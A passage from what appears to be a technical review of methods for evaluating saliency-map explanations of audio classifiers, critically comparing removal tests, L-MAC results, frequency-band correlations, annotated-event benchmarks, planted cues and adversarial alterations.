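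The remaining option is to report how much the map varies with the settings. Bansal and colleagues propose judging explainers partly by this sensitivity. For a single recording, a user could show how often each segment ranks in the top three across seeds and fills. In the second row of the fill table, segments 2 and 6 each appear under four of the five fills, while 3, 4, 8 and 9 each appear under only one. A reader could reasonably trust 2 and 6 more, although all five fills can share a flaw.

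The reported spread depends on the range of settings tested. For occlusion on ResNet-50, the average SSIM was 0.96 when patch sizes ranged from 52 to 54 pixels and 0.82 when they ranged from 5 to 53 pixels, so an author can make a method look stable by testing a narrow range. A study should explain why its range covers the settings a reasonable user might choose. A small spread is also not evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that always highlighted the middle second of a clip, whatever the classifier did, would have no spread.

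## Tests that remove the highlighted sound and watch the classifier

A saliency map can stay the same under every seed and every fill and still have little to do with how the classifier works, so removal tests check the map against the classifier. FF is the fall in the class score when the highlighted part is removed, and AD is the percentage of the score lost when only that part remains. In their 2024 evaluation of L-MAC, Paissan and colleagues used three more scores, all computed from the part the mask keeps.

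Average increase (AI) is the percentage of recordings for which the classifier is more confident about the kept part than about the whole recording:

$$\mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_{n,\text{kept}})_c > f(x_n)_c\right]$$

Average gain (AG) measures the size of the rise, as a percentage of the largest rise possible:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max\left(0,\; f(x_{n,\text{kept}})_c - f(x_n)_c\right)}{1-f(x_n)_c}$$

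Input fidelity (Fid-In) is the share of recordings whose kept part gets the same label as the whole. Higher is better for all three.

The garden clip scores 0.80 for "dog" as a whole and 0.60 with only its two bright seconds. Suppose again that a second clip scores 0.50 as a whole and 0.55 with only its highlighted part. Only the second clip's score rises, so AI is 50%. It rises by 0.05 out of a possible 0.50, or 10%, and averaging that with the garden clip's zero gives an AG of 5%. If the classifier's probabilities sum to one, any label above 0.5 must be the top one, so both highlighted parts are still classified as "dog" and Fid-In is 1.

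A mask that keeps the whole recording doesn't single out any part of it, but it gets a perfect AD of 0 and Fid-In of 1. Its FF is also close to the maximum, because removing the highlighted sound leaves silence. It scores poorly only on AI and AG, where it gets 0.

### Deletion curves, insertion curves and retraining

Computing these scores requires turning the map into a mask, which means deciding how far to turn down a moderately important cell. Deletion and insertion curves avoid that decision because they need only the order of importance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations (2026)*, a study of breast MRI scans, uses the common version. Deletion starts with the complete input and removes its parts from most to least important, while insertion starts with an empty input and restores them in the same order. The score is the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A faithful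 map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

The garden clip can be divided into five two-second stretches, one of which contains both bright seconds. If deleting the stretches in a map's order, most highlighted first, takes the "dog" score from 0.80 to 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the area under the curve is about 0.22. With a map that ranks the stretches in reverse, the bright seconds are deleted last, and the scores might be 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.05, with an area of 0.65.

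The second curve, read backwards, is also the insertion curve of the first map. This explains an apparent contradiction between studies. *What Pixels Are Enough? (2026)*, which is about images, also describes a deletion test, but it deletes the least important pixels first and treats a large area under the curve as good. That test is an insertion test except for the fill and the stopping point.

In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) used both curves for speech recognisers, which output text instead of a single label. They removed the highest-ranked frames and tracked the rise in word errors, then added the same frames to a masked recording and tracked how quickly accuracy returned. They call such results proxy evidence and don't claim that the curves prove their explainer faithful.

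In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the researcher computes a saliency map for every recording, deletes the highest-scoring cells of each spectrogram (the top 10%, for example), and trains a new classifier on what is left, rather than testing the original one. The researcher then repeats this with larger percentages. If accuracy falls faster than it does after random deletion, the maps highlighted sound that carried information about the labels.

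### L-MAC's comparison on environmental sounds

Paissan and colleagues explained the decisions of CNN14, a network with 12 convolutional layers. They trained it to recognise the 50 sound classes of ESC-50, with background noise from the WHAM! collection mixed into the recordings. They trained it on three of the dataset's five parts, and it correctly labelled 78% and 75% of the recordings in the other two. They trained L-MAC's decoder on the same three parts.

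The in-domain test used the two held-out parts with the same kind of noise. For the out-of-domain test, they mixed recordings from those parts with each other, so that each clip contained two sounds. These are the results with masks on the STFT, with the in-domain value first in each cell:

| Explainer | AI (higher is better) | AD (lower is better) | AG (higher is better) | FF (higher is better) | Fid-In (higher is better) |
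|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 36.25 / 60.63 | 1.15 / 4.82 | 23.50 / 35.85 | 0.20 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50 / 14.12 | 10.11 / 17.62 | 1.47 / 7.46 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 / 0.37 | 15.45 / 31.15 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 / 0.12 | 15.71 / 31.84 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.13 |
| SHAP | 0.00 / 0.00 | 15.79 / 31.81 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.14 |

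L-MAC has the best value in every column, both in and out of domain, and Grad-CAM is second in almost all of them. Grad-CAM's out-of-domain Fid-In of 0.00 is probably an error, since Grad-CAM reached 0.69 when the team applied its masks to the mel spectrogram.

The in-domain values may also be half what they should be. Paissan and colleagues report two measures that describe the map alone. Sparseness is higher when importance is concentrated in a few cells, and complexity is higher when importance is spread out. From the in-domain test to the out-of-domain test, the plain gradient's sparseness rises from 0.39 to 0.76 and its complexity from 5.48 to 11.06. Maps are unlikely to become so much more concentrated and so much more spread out at once. Both measures roughly double for every explainer in the table except Grad-CAM. The simplest explanation is that the program divided the in-domain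 totals by twice the number of recordings.

If so, the ranking within the in-domain test still stands, because the mistake affects every explainer equally. But it matters for the follow-up study, in which Mancini and colleagues reused L-MAC's published values and reported that LMAC-TD's best version raised FF from 0.20 to 0.42 and Fid-In from 0.42 to 0.91. Doubling L-MAC's values gives an FF of 0.40 and a Fid-In of 0.84, which would remove most of that lead, and would put L-MAC slightly ahead on AI (72.5 against 69.75). LMAC-TD's sparseness and complexity are about the same in and out of domain, which fits this explanation. The mistake is still inferred from the printed numbers, and only the evaluation code could confirm it.

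### How much sound each mask kept

The explainers in this comparison also kept very different amounts of sound. In a further test, Paissan and colleagues added white noise to the recordings and reported the mean value of each mask, where 1 means that the mask kept everything:

| Mask | Mean value | FF | AD | Fid-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 1 | 0.34 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.28 | 20.88 | 0.51 |
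| L-MAC | 0.06 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Plain gradient | 0.016 | 0.05 | 26.31 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.10 | 25.60 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.04 | 26.37 | 0.09 |
| SHAP | 0.004 | 0.05 | 26.34 | 0.12 |

A mask with a mean of 0.01 multiplies the magnitudes by 0.01 on average. If it did so evenly, the kept part would be 40 dB quieter than the recording. The AD values of the last four explainers are within a point of each other, which may be because the classifier received little more than silence from all of them. Such low mask values could also explain their low FF, because removing about 1% of a sound seldom changes its label.

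How small these masks are depends on how the map is scaled, which Paissan and colleagues don't describe for the gradient methods. A common choice is to divide the map by its largest value. If one cell is a hundred times brighter than most others, this sets most of the mask to about 0.01, even if the map ranks the cells well. Setting the brightest 6% of cells to one and the rest to zero would have given every explainer's masks the same mean as L-MAC's. The published scores don't show whether an explainer chose the wrong cells or chose good cells but kept too little of them.

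Dividing FF by the mean mask value doesn't solve the problem, because there is no reason to expect the score to fall in proportion to the amount of sound removed. The division would put SHAP first, at about 12 (0.05 / 0.004), and give L-MAC only 5.5. A better comparison would give all explainers masks of the same size and include a random mask of that size.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is more convincing. Grad-CAM kept three times as much sound as L-MAC and still lost far more of the class score, so L-MAC's advantage can't come from keeping more. L-MAC's FF of 0.33 is also close to the 0.34 that results from removing the whole recording. Paissan and colleagues conclude that the sound outside L-MAC's masks mattered little to the classifier, which is reasonable for masks with a mean of 0.06. The FF values alone would not support that conclusion, because a mask that keeps everything would get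 almost the same FF.

L-MAC has another advantage in this test because its decoder is trained with a loss that contains nearly the same quantities that AD and FF measure. The gradient methods have no such training. The results therefore show that what L-MAC learned carries over to new recordings, but they are weaker evidence that its maps describe the classifier's original decision.

With white noise added, L-MAC's AI score was 84%, meaning the classifier was more confident about the part L-MAC kept than about the full recording 84% of the time. The mask may have removed noise that was hiding the sound, or it may have created a pattern that the classifier responded to. White noise has energy at every frequency and moment, so a bark-shaped mask would give even plain noise the shape of a bark. Applying masks from dog recordings to white noise alone would show how often the classifier responds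 to the shape of the mask.

ROAR gives L-MAC some independent support, since L-MAC's decoder was not trained for that test. Averaged over three runs, the accuracy of the retrained classifiers fell faster when Paissan and colleagues removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest than when they removed cells at random. But random deletion is a weak baseline, because many cells in a spectrogram contain almost no energy. Ranking cells by loudness would probably beat it too. The test compared L-MAC only with random deletion, so it also doesn't show that L-MAC is better than Grad-CAM.

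### Five frequency bands and fourteen machines

Buck and colleagues measured how much their model depended on each frequency band, then checked whether the saliency maps ranked the bands in the same order. This avoided turning the maps into masks. The model, which detects faults in machines, is trained on recordings of normal operation and gives each new recording an anomaly score based on its distance from them. The data covered 14 types of machine, including fans, bearings, valves and toy trains, with 200 test recordings for each.

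For every recording, they divided the spectrogram from 0 to 8,000 Hz into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero, and measured the absolute change in the anomaly score. They also averaged each map's importance within each band and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of five numbers.

| Explainer | Overall, as published | Plain average over machines | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
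|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.82 | 0.529 (toy drone) | 0.976 (fan) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.44 | −0.253 (toy train) | 0.922 (toy car) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.49 | 0.353 (valve) | 0.949 (grinder) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.38 | 0.090 (bandsaw) | 0.751 (valve) |

Occlusion did best overall, but Buck and colleagues warn that the test favours it, because removing whole bands closely resembles occluding small patches. A high correlation therefore partly shows that removing small pieces gives similar results to removing large ones. This is informative, since the results can differ when sounds substitute for each other, but it isn't an independent reason to trust occlusion.

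The order of the other explainers is less certain than it appears from the overall values. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of integrated gradients in the published figures but behind it in the plain average. The difference arises because Buck and colleagues applied the Fisher transformation before averaging, which gives extra weight to correlations near 1. Grad-CAM has a few very high values and three negative ones. It was a good guide to the important bands for the toy car but tended to rank them in the wrong order for the toy train. Occlusion came first on only nine of the 14 machines.

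Five bands also make the test coarse, because there are only 120 ways to rank them and a random ranking reaches a correlation of 0.5 or more 22.5% of the time. Averaging over 200 recordings reduces the effect of chance, but recordings of the same machine are alike, so they aren't 200 independent checks. The printed p-values don't help much. SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 on the bandsaw has a p-value of 0.000, while a correlation of 0.595 for integrated gradients has one of 0.861, and those can't both be right if the samples are the same size. With bands this wide, the test also can't show whether a map found the right harmonic or the right moment.

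A loudness baseline would make the results easier to interpret. The maps concentrated on low and middle frequencies, which Buck and colleagues note are usually the most energetic. If removing the loudest band usually changes the score most, using the average spectrogram as a map would also produce a good correlation. This effect would particularly favor integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and a reference, because the reference here was zero.

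The study also shows that a band can influence the model without helping it. On the development machines, removing the lowest band reduced detection performance (the area under the ROC curve) from 73.5% to 63.0%, but removing the highest band raised it to 76.8%. The correlation test ignores this difference because it uses the size of the change in the anomaly score, whatever its direction. This is the right choice for testing faithfulness, because a map should highlight the highest band if the model relies on it, even if the model would do better without it.

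### Masked sound is unlike the training data

When the score falls after a deletion, the deletion may have removed evidence the classifier used, or the gap itself may have disrupted the classifier. Ranjan and colleagues point out that masking speech can break its continuity over time. Consonants such as "p" and "t" also contain a brief silence, so a gap filled with zeros could add a cue as well as remove one.

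Gomez and Mouchère (2023) studied this problem for images in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*. The ranking of explainers by removal score often changes from one image to the next, and Gomez and Mouchère suggest that unfamiliar masked images make the classifier behave erratically. They measured the agreement between rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no better than chance.

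They included masked images in the classifier's training and report that this made the rankings more consistent, though the improvement depended on the score, the dataset and the explainers. The same could be done for audio, and SpecAugment already partly does it by masking blocks of time and frequency during training. This helps a laboratory that can train its own classifier, but not a forensic examiner who must explain an existing detector's decision, because retraining would produce a different detector.

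ROAR has the same drawback, but more severely. Suppose a classifier relies only on the first of two barks, and a faithful map highlights only that one. A classifier retrained without that bark can learn to use the second, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map fails the test. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, because every explainer needs its own set of retrained classifiers.

A less demanding response is to keep the original classifier and delete random pieces with the same size and shape as the highlighted ones. If gaps alone lower the score, the random deletions should lower it about as much. In the L2I experiment by Parekh and colleagues, random deletions hardly changed the score, so gaps alone could not explain the fall from deleting the highlighted pieces. This control is less reliable when the highlighted sound is loud and the random pieces are mostly quiet, because a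 gap in a loud passage is more abrupt.

### The test has its own fill and cut-off

A removal test requires most of the same choices as a perturbation explainer. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability (2025)* tests images by replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a blurred version until none of the original is left. It uses blurring because blurred images are closer to natural ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* fills the removed pixels with the average of each colour channel and stops at 90%, then runs a second test that estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings and adds noise. Buck and colleagues used zeros. Audio has no standard fill, and the experiments with SoundLIME showed that changing the fill can change which segments seem to matter.

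Comparing explainers with a deletion test can be circular if the test masks sound the same way one of them does. If one explainer masks with zeros and another with noise, a test that uses zeros favors the first, because it has already measured what happens when zeros replace a segment. A test that uses noise would favor the second.

The cut-off can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that deleting the top 5% of segments lowers the "dog" score to 0.40 with map A and 0.55 with map B, but deleting the top 20% lowers it to 0.35 with A and 0.10 with B. Map A highlights the single most important segment, while B highlights more of the important ones overall. A study that reported only one cut-off would make one map look clearly better. The area under the curve uses all the cut-offs, but it reduces each curve to one number, so it doesn't show that the curves cross.

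Researchers can deal with both problems by repeating the test with several fills and cut-offs chosen in advance. If L-MAC beat Grad-CAM with each of three fills (zeros, average energy and background noise), the choice of fill would hardly matter for that comparison. If the winner changed, researchers could say which explainer was more faithful only for a particular kind of removal.

### Different scores rank the same maps differently

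In several of LMAC-TD's results, the scores lead to different conclusions. With added white noise, the LMAC-TD version with a mixing weight of 0.75 has a slightly better FF than L-MAC (0.35 against 0.33) but a much worse AI (63.5 against 83.6). In the in-domain test, AI ranged from 46.5 to 69.75 depending on the mixing weight, while FF stayed at 0.42.

A likely reason is that FF has a ceiling. Once a mask has removed everything that supports the label, removing more sound can lower the score only slightly. Removing the entire recording gave an FF of 0.34 in the white-noise test, so L-MAC and LMAC-TD were both at about the maximum. AI can still vary there because it depends on what the mask keeps. FF also rises when a mask highlights a suppressor variable such as the hum band, and Bolaños and colleagues found that it conflicted with human annotations of where the sound event was.

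Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts don't depend on faulty experiments. They consider three scores from the wider literature. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the selected features are missing, like FF. Sufficiency is the fall when only those features remain, which makes it close to AD. Infidelity checks whether the map's values predict the effects of changes to the input:

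$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\Big(f(x)_c - f(x-\delta)_c - \sum_i a_i\,\delta_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the map's value for input $i$, $\delta$ is a random change to the inputs, and $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}$ is the average over such changes. Lower infidelity is better. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

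Infidelity and comprehensiveness can favor different maps. Suppose a clip has two segments, and removing the first lowers the score by 0.40 while removing the second lowers it by 0.35. Map A gives them 0.36 and 0.37, and map B gives them 0.80 and 0.10. A's values are close to the true effects, so its infidelity over these two removals is 0.001, against 0.11 for B. But A ranks the second segment above the first. If the test deletes only the top-ranked segment, the score falls by 0.35 with A and 0.40 with B, so B scores better on comprehensiveness.

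Shanklin and colleagues think that none of these scores has to be wrong. In their view, an explanation is faithful if what it means about the model is accurate, but a list of importance values can be read in several ways. It could mean that the decision depends on the highlighted sound, that this sound would be enough for the same decision, or that the values predict the effects of removal. They therefore argue that researchers should choose the score that fits the explanation's use and justify the choice. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit.

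For audio, this suggests using FF or a deletion curve when an engineer wants to know whether a fake-speech detector would fail without a certain silence. When a householder will hear a short excerpt as the reason for an alarm, AD and Fid-In fit better, together with a limit on the excerpt's length. However, a researcher who picks the score after seeing the results can usually find a use that justifies it. The approach also leaves some choices open. In the lending example, Shanklin and colleagues could justify a reference near the approval threshold, but not a rule for dividing credit between features that act together.

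Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent definitions. Mancini and colleagues describe AD as the loss of confidence when the highlighted part is removed, but they reuse values from Paissan and colleagues, whose formula measures the loss when only that part remains. Ranjan and colleagues report an "area over the perturbation curve" for which lower is better, while Shanklin and colleagues list a score of the same name for which higher is better. A reader who compared the numbers without checking the formulas could mistake the least faithful explainer for the most faithful.

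*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) goes further, concluding from experiments on images that existing evaluations don't compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. That seems too strong for the audio comparisons. L-MAC beats Grad-CAM on every ESC-50 score, even though Grad-CAM kept more sound in the test that reported mask sizes. L-MAC's lead over integrated gradients and SHAP is much harder to interpret until someone repeats the test with masks of equal size.

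## Tests on sounds where the cause of the decision is known

In a removal test, researchers infer what a classifier used from how it responds to damaged recordings. In a known-answer test, they choose or build recordings in which they know which part should have caused the decision, then check whether the saliency map highlights that part. Scoring the map doesn't involve deleting anything, so the test needs no fill or cut-off of its own. However, a recording can contain a sound that matches the label but that the classifier didn't use.

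### A benchmark built on annotated events

Bolaños and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark from five tasks in which the time of each relevant event is known:

| Task | Classifier | Source of the known answer | Clips explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the word "little" in read speech | Small network on top of wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model | Software that aligns a transcript with the recording | 50 |
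| Detect dog sounds | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Human annotators | 44 |
| Detect speech | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Human annotators | 71 |
| Detect music | Audio Spectrogram Transformer | Human annotators | 52 |
| Count the kick drums among ten drum hits | Similar to the keyword network, with an added layer that processes the sequence in order | The program that assembled the clips | 50 |

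The keyword classifier learned from 500 utterances containing the word "little" and 500 without it, and was right 82% of the time. The drum task used 6,000 random sequences of kick, snare, tom and cymbal recordings, with zero to five kicks in each. The drum classifier counted the kicks correctly in 97% of cases.

The explainers used the settings listed for the dog clips, including 100-millisecond segments and 3,000 masked copies. The copies were split about equally among the nine combinations of run length and masked share.

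The benchmark counts a segment as part of the event if at least about 90 of its 100 milliseconds lie inside the annotation, and as outside the event if none do. It ignores the other segments. A map's score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen event segment has a higher importance than a randomly chosen segment outside the event. For example, if a clip has ten segments, two of which contain a bark, and the map ranks these two first and fourth, the bark segment ranks higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one bark segment and one other segment, so the AUC is 0.875. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

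Bolaños and colleagues explained only clips that contained the event and that the classifier labelled correctly, because a wrong decision may rest on something outside the annotation. For the three AudioSet tasks, they also dropped the half of these clips with the lower scores. These choices make the known answer more trustworthy, but they limit the results to clear, confident decisions. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how good the maps are for investigating a false alarm.

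### How the settings affected the score

The team tested three surrogate models (a linear regression, a version of SHAP and a random forest), each with zeros and with noise as the fill. All six combinations scored well above 0.5 on every task, and the random forest was always the best surrogate. Its advantage fits the earlier calculation with two barks, in which a linear surrogate could not represent one sound substituting for another.

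Noise was the better fill for drums, and zeros were better for dogs, speech and music. The last three tasks, all from AudioSet, share one classifier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three classifiers would be. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that the best fill may depend on the classifier, and say that this needs more experiments. In the earlier study of a singing detector, the average energy of the excerpt worked best, so users still have no single fill that they could adopt for every classifier.

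Changing the linear surrogate's kernel or regulariser had no effect in preliminary experiments. This is consistent with the calculation in which changing the kernel reversed a ranking, because all the masks in the benchmark removed roughly 20 to 40% of the clip. The copies were therefore about equally similar to the original, and a kernel would give them similar weights. With 3,000 copies and around 100 segments, the regression also needed little penalty to keep its coefficients stable. Both settings could matter more with fewer copies or a wider range of masks.

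The team dropped SHAP's condition that the linear model exactly match the classifier's score for a completely masked clip. This condition probably hurt because none of the other copies were close to completely masked. It forces the linear model to match the classifier's response to ten seconds of silence or noise, so the model fits the copies that still contain most of the sound less well.

On the drums, mixing run lengths and masked shares also gave better maps than almost any single combination of the two, even though the total number of copies was the same. The benchmark does not compare segment lengths or numbers of copies, so it offers no evidence that 100 milliseconds or 3,000 copies are good choices.

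### The keyword result and the shortened annotations

On the keyword task, every explainer had an average AUC of almost 1.0. This shows that a perfect score is achievable, and Bolaños and colleagues take the result as support for the benchmark. They also infer that the classifier needs the full word to tell "little" from all other words. This inference may be too strong, because "little" lasts perhaps a third of a second and the scoring ignores segments at the edges of the word, so often only two or three segments count as the event. With so few segments, it would be hard to distinguish a classifier that used most of the word from one that used all of it.

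The explainers may also be useful for finding when sounds occur. The classifier had learned only whether each utterance contained the word, not when, yet the maps located the word almost perfectly. A team could therefore train a classifier on whole-clip labels, which take much less work to collect than timed labels, and read the times of sound events off the maps.

Scores were lower on the other tasks, perhaps because the annotations covered too much. Most of a drum hit's energy comes at the start, so the end of an annotated kick is nearly silent. A faithful map would give that part little weight and so score lower. To measure this effect, the team excluded progressively more of the end of each kick from the scoring. When only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick counted, the best explainer's AUC was very close to 1.0.

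The ranking of the six explainers stayed the same as the annotations became shorter. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can be used to choose settings even if the annotations include some irrelevant sound, as long as they also contain the important part. They want more evidence from other classifiers and datasets. A decaying drum hit is an easy case because the important part is known to be at the start. But the classifier might use the end of one dog's bark and the beginning of another's, and then no fixed way of trimming the annotations would show what the map should highlight.

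### FF and AUC choose different explainers

AUC requires annotations, which are expensive, so Bolaños and colleagues checked whether FF could replace it. The two scores followed very different trends at every cut-off they tried. On the drums, SHAP had the best FF score and the worst AUC score.

The counting task may explain part of this. Suppose a clip has ten segments with one drum hit in each, and three of the hits are kicks. The classifier outputs "three". Map A ranks the three kicks first, second and third, for an AUC of 1. Map B ranks one kick first and the other two last, for an AUC of 0.33. Deleting the top 10% of segments removes one kick in both cases, so the count drops to two and the score for "three" falls sharply by the same amount. FF is therefore the same for both maps at this cut-off.

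The team also tried deleting the same share of each clip as the annotated events occupied. On the drums, this brought FF closer to AUC, which supports the idea that a fixed cut-off was part of the problem. It did not help on the AudioSet clips. For dog sounds, noise scored better than zeros as the fill on FF, but worse on AUC.

On the drums, AUC deserves more trust than FF because a program placed the kicks and recorded where they were. The choice is less clear on AudioSet, where AUC depends on people having marked every event. In one clip, the map highlighted a bark that the annotators had missed, and the benchmark counted this as an error. When FF and AUC disagree about AudioSet clips, the explainer, the annotation or the removal test could be at fault.

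### Planting a cough

Researchers have better reason to believe that a classifier uses a cue if they planted it in the training data. Bolaños and colleagues inserted coughs from a set of 40 at random moments in "happy" utterances. The random forest with a zero fill located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

For the classifier trained without coughs, the map that peaked on "great" had smaller peaks on "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". It also gave some importance to a cough added to the same utterance. That is reasonable, since an unfamiliar noise can disturb a classifier that never learned to use it. But this means some of the 0.92 AUC may come from the cough being conspicuous. The AUC for the classifier trained without coughs would show how much, but the paper doesn't report it.

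Bolaños and colleagues write that such maps would expose the problem even if nobody had known about it. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers knew to look for a cough. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) worked outside audio, training models to rely on planted cues. They tested whether three types of explanation, including saliency maps, would help a user who didn't know what the cue was, and concluded that they may not. A developer who sees a peak in the middle of an utterance still has to listen to that moment, recognise the sound as irrelevant, and notice that it recurs in other recordings.

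### Looking for unknown shortcuts in many clips

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, a follow-up from September 2026, tries to automate these steps. It pairs five target sounds with companions that often occur alongside them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, the researchers trained one classifier on clips in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on clips without the companion. Every classifier chose among the same five target sounds. For each classifier, the researchers used 500 clips of each sound, with a fifth set aside for validation and testing.

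They then tested the first classifier on clips with and without the companion sound to check whether it had learned the shortcut. The recall in the table is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other classes combined, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Description that exposed the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
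| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The drop is statistically significant for the first four pairs. The classifier for liquids depended so heavily on women's voices that without them it did little better than guessing. The dog classifier apparently ignored the clock, which made it a useful control.

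To find the shortcuts, the program had six audio-language models describe the highlighted sound in 30 clips per class. A text model then condensed each model's descriptions of a class into five recurring concepts. A concept counted if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six models. This clearly exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds and wind, the result was the vague "continuous sound", although one model's descriptions alone led to "wind". No clock appeared among the concepts for dogs.

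The researchers tried six thresholds for silencing the less important segments and two ways of filling them, for a total of 12 combinations. They report results for only one, the 90th percentile with zeros, and do not explain the choice. If they chose it because it exposed the most shortcuts, another set of recordings would probably give a lower success rate. With only four shortcuts to find, one more miss would lower the rate from 75% to 50%.

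The paper treats the absence of "laughter" from the concepts of the second applause classifier as evidence that the method isolates shortcuts. But that classifier's clips contained no laughter, so the concept was very unlikely to appear if the explained clips came from the same collection. Explaining both classifiers on the same clips with laughter would be a better comparison. Describing randomly chosen segments would also be a useful control, since laughter may be audible in much of a clip regardless of the map's quality. The missing clock counts in the method's favour, but an audio-language model can also overlook a quiet tick more easily than a voice.

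### Altering a recording until the decision changes

A third way to know the cause of a decision is to alter a recording so that an existing classifier changes its output. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) did this with a singing detector in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*. They used adversarial examples, which are recordings with changes meant to be too slight for a listener to notice but enough to reverse the classifier's decision. Because they knew exactly what they had changed, they could check whether LIME highlighted those changes.

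The test divided each 1.6-second spectrogram into 20 blocks, five along the time axis by four along the frequency axis, and used 8,192 masked copies. The masked blocks were filled with the average energy. Filling them with zeros or the minimum gave similar results overall.

In a first, easy test, Praher and colleagues drew visible shapes on spectrograms of music without singing until the detector wrongly detected singing. LIME's explanations highlighted the drawings. The researchers remark that they could have stopped there and declared the explanations trustworthy.

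The subtle alterations were harder to find. For each altered excerpt, the researchers took the three blocks that LIME ranked highest and applied the alteration to the original recording in those blocks only. If the blocks explained the new answer, the partial alteration should have been enough to produce it. They repeated the test with every block that had a positive LIME weight. As a baseline, they used an equal number of blocks chosen by the size of the alteration. The table shows how often the answer changed:

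| New answer | What the researchers altered | LIME's top three blocks | All blocks with positive LIME weight | As many blocks, chosen by size of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Singing" | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| "Singing" | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| "No singing" | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| "No singing" | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Three blocks were usually not enough, and for almost any number of blocks, choosing them by size worked better than choosing them with LIME. A user could not choose by size in practice, because this baseline requires knowing the alteration, but it shows that better choices than LIME's existed.

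The clearest test used excerpts in which altering a single block reversed the classifier's decision. When set to return one block, LIME returned the right one in less than half of these excerpts, though this was still better than the 5% expected from random guessing. When three or five blocks were altered, LIME rarely found all of them.

Praher and colleagues also checked whether a user could tell correct explanations from incorrect ones by their fidelity score, which measures how well the linear surrogate predicts the classifier's scores for the masked copies. The average fidelity score was only slightly higher for correct explanations, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped heavily. A surrogate can predict the scores for most of the masked copies well and still rank the wrong block first.

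LIME did badly on these tests, but some of its failures may not be errors. LIME is meant to show what supports the new answer, which can include more than the alteration that changed it. Suppose the detector answers "singing" above 0.51, and an excerpt without singing scores 0.45, of which a guitar contributes 0.30. An alteration that adds 0.10 raises the score to 0.55 and changes the answer to "singing". A faithful map of the altered excerpt would still rank the guitar above the alteration, and the test would count that as a failure. The researchers could check how often this happens by subtracting the original excerpt's map from the altered excerpt's map, which would remove most of the guitar's contribution.

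*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to images. Its audio results are the same 41% and 32% that the earlier paper gives for altered spectrograms, so they aren't an independent confirmation. It adds a comparison of 13 explainers on five image classifiers, where all the explainers again often missed the altered regions. LIME did best when the segments were superpixels (patches of similar pixels), with its top three segments changing the label in 38 to 69% of cases, depending on the classifier. For plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third gradient method, the range was 19 to 60%. Smoothing the gradients with noise improved results on some classifiers and worsened them on others.

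The shape of the segments also mattered. For one image classifier, LIME's rate was 45% with superpixels and 18% with rectangles. Part of this difference comes from the number of segments, because three of about 11 superpixels cover more of an image than three of 16 rectangles. When Hoedt and colleagues compared equal percentages of segments, LIME still did better with superpixels, but the gradient methods did better with rectangles. For music, LIME divides the spectrogram into rectangles, and it is unknown whether another division would have improved the singing detector's maps.

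### Dividing speech by phonemes or by the clock

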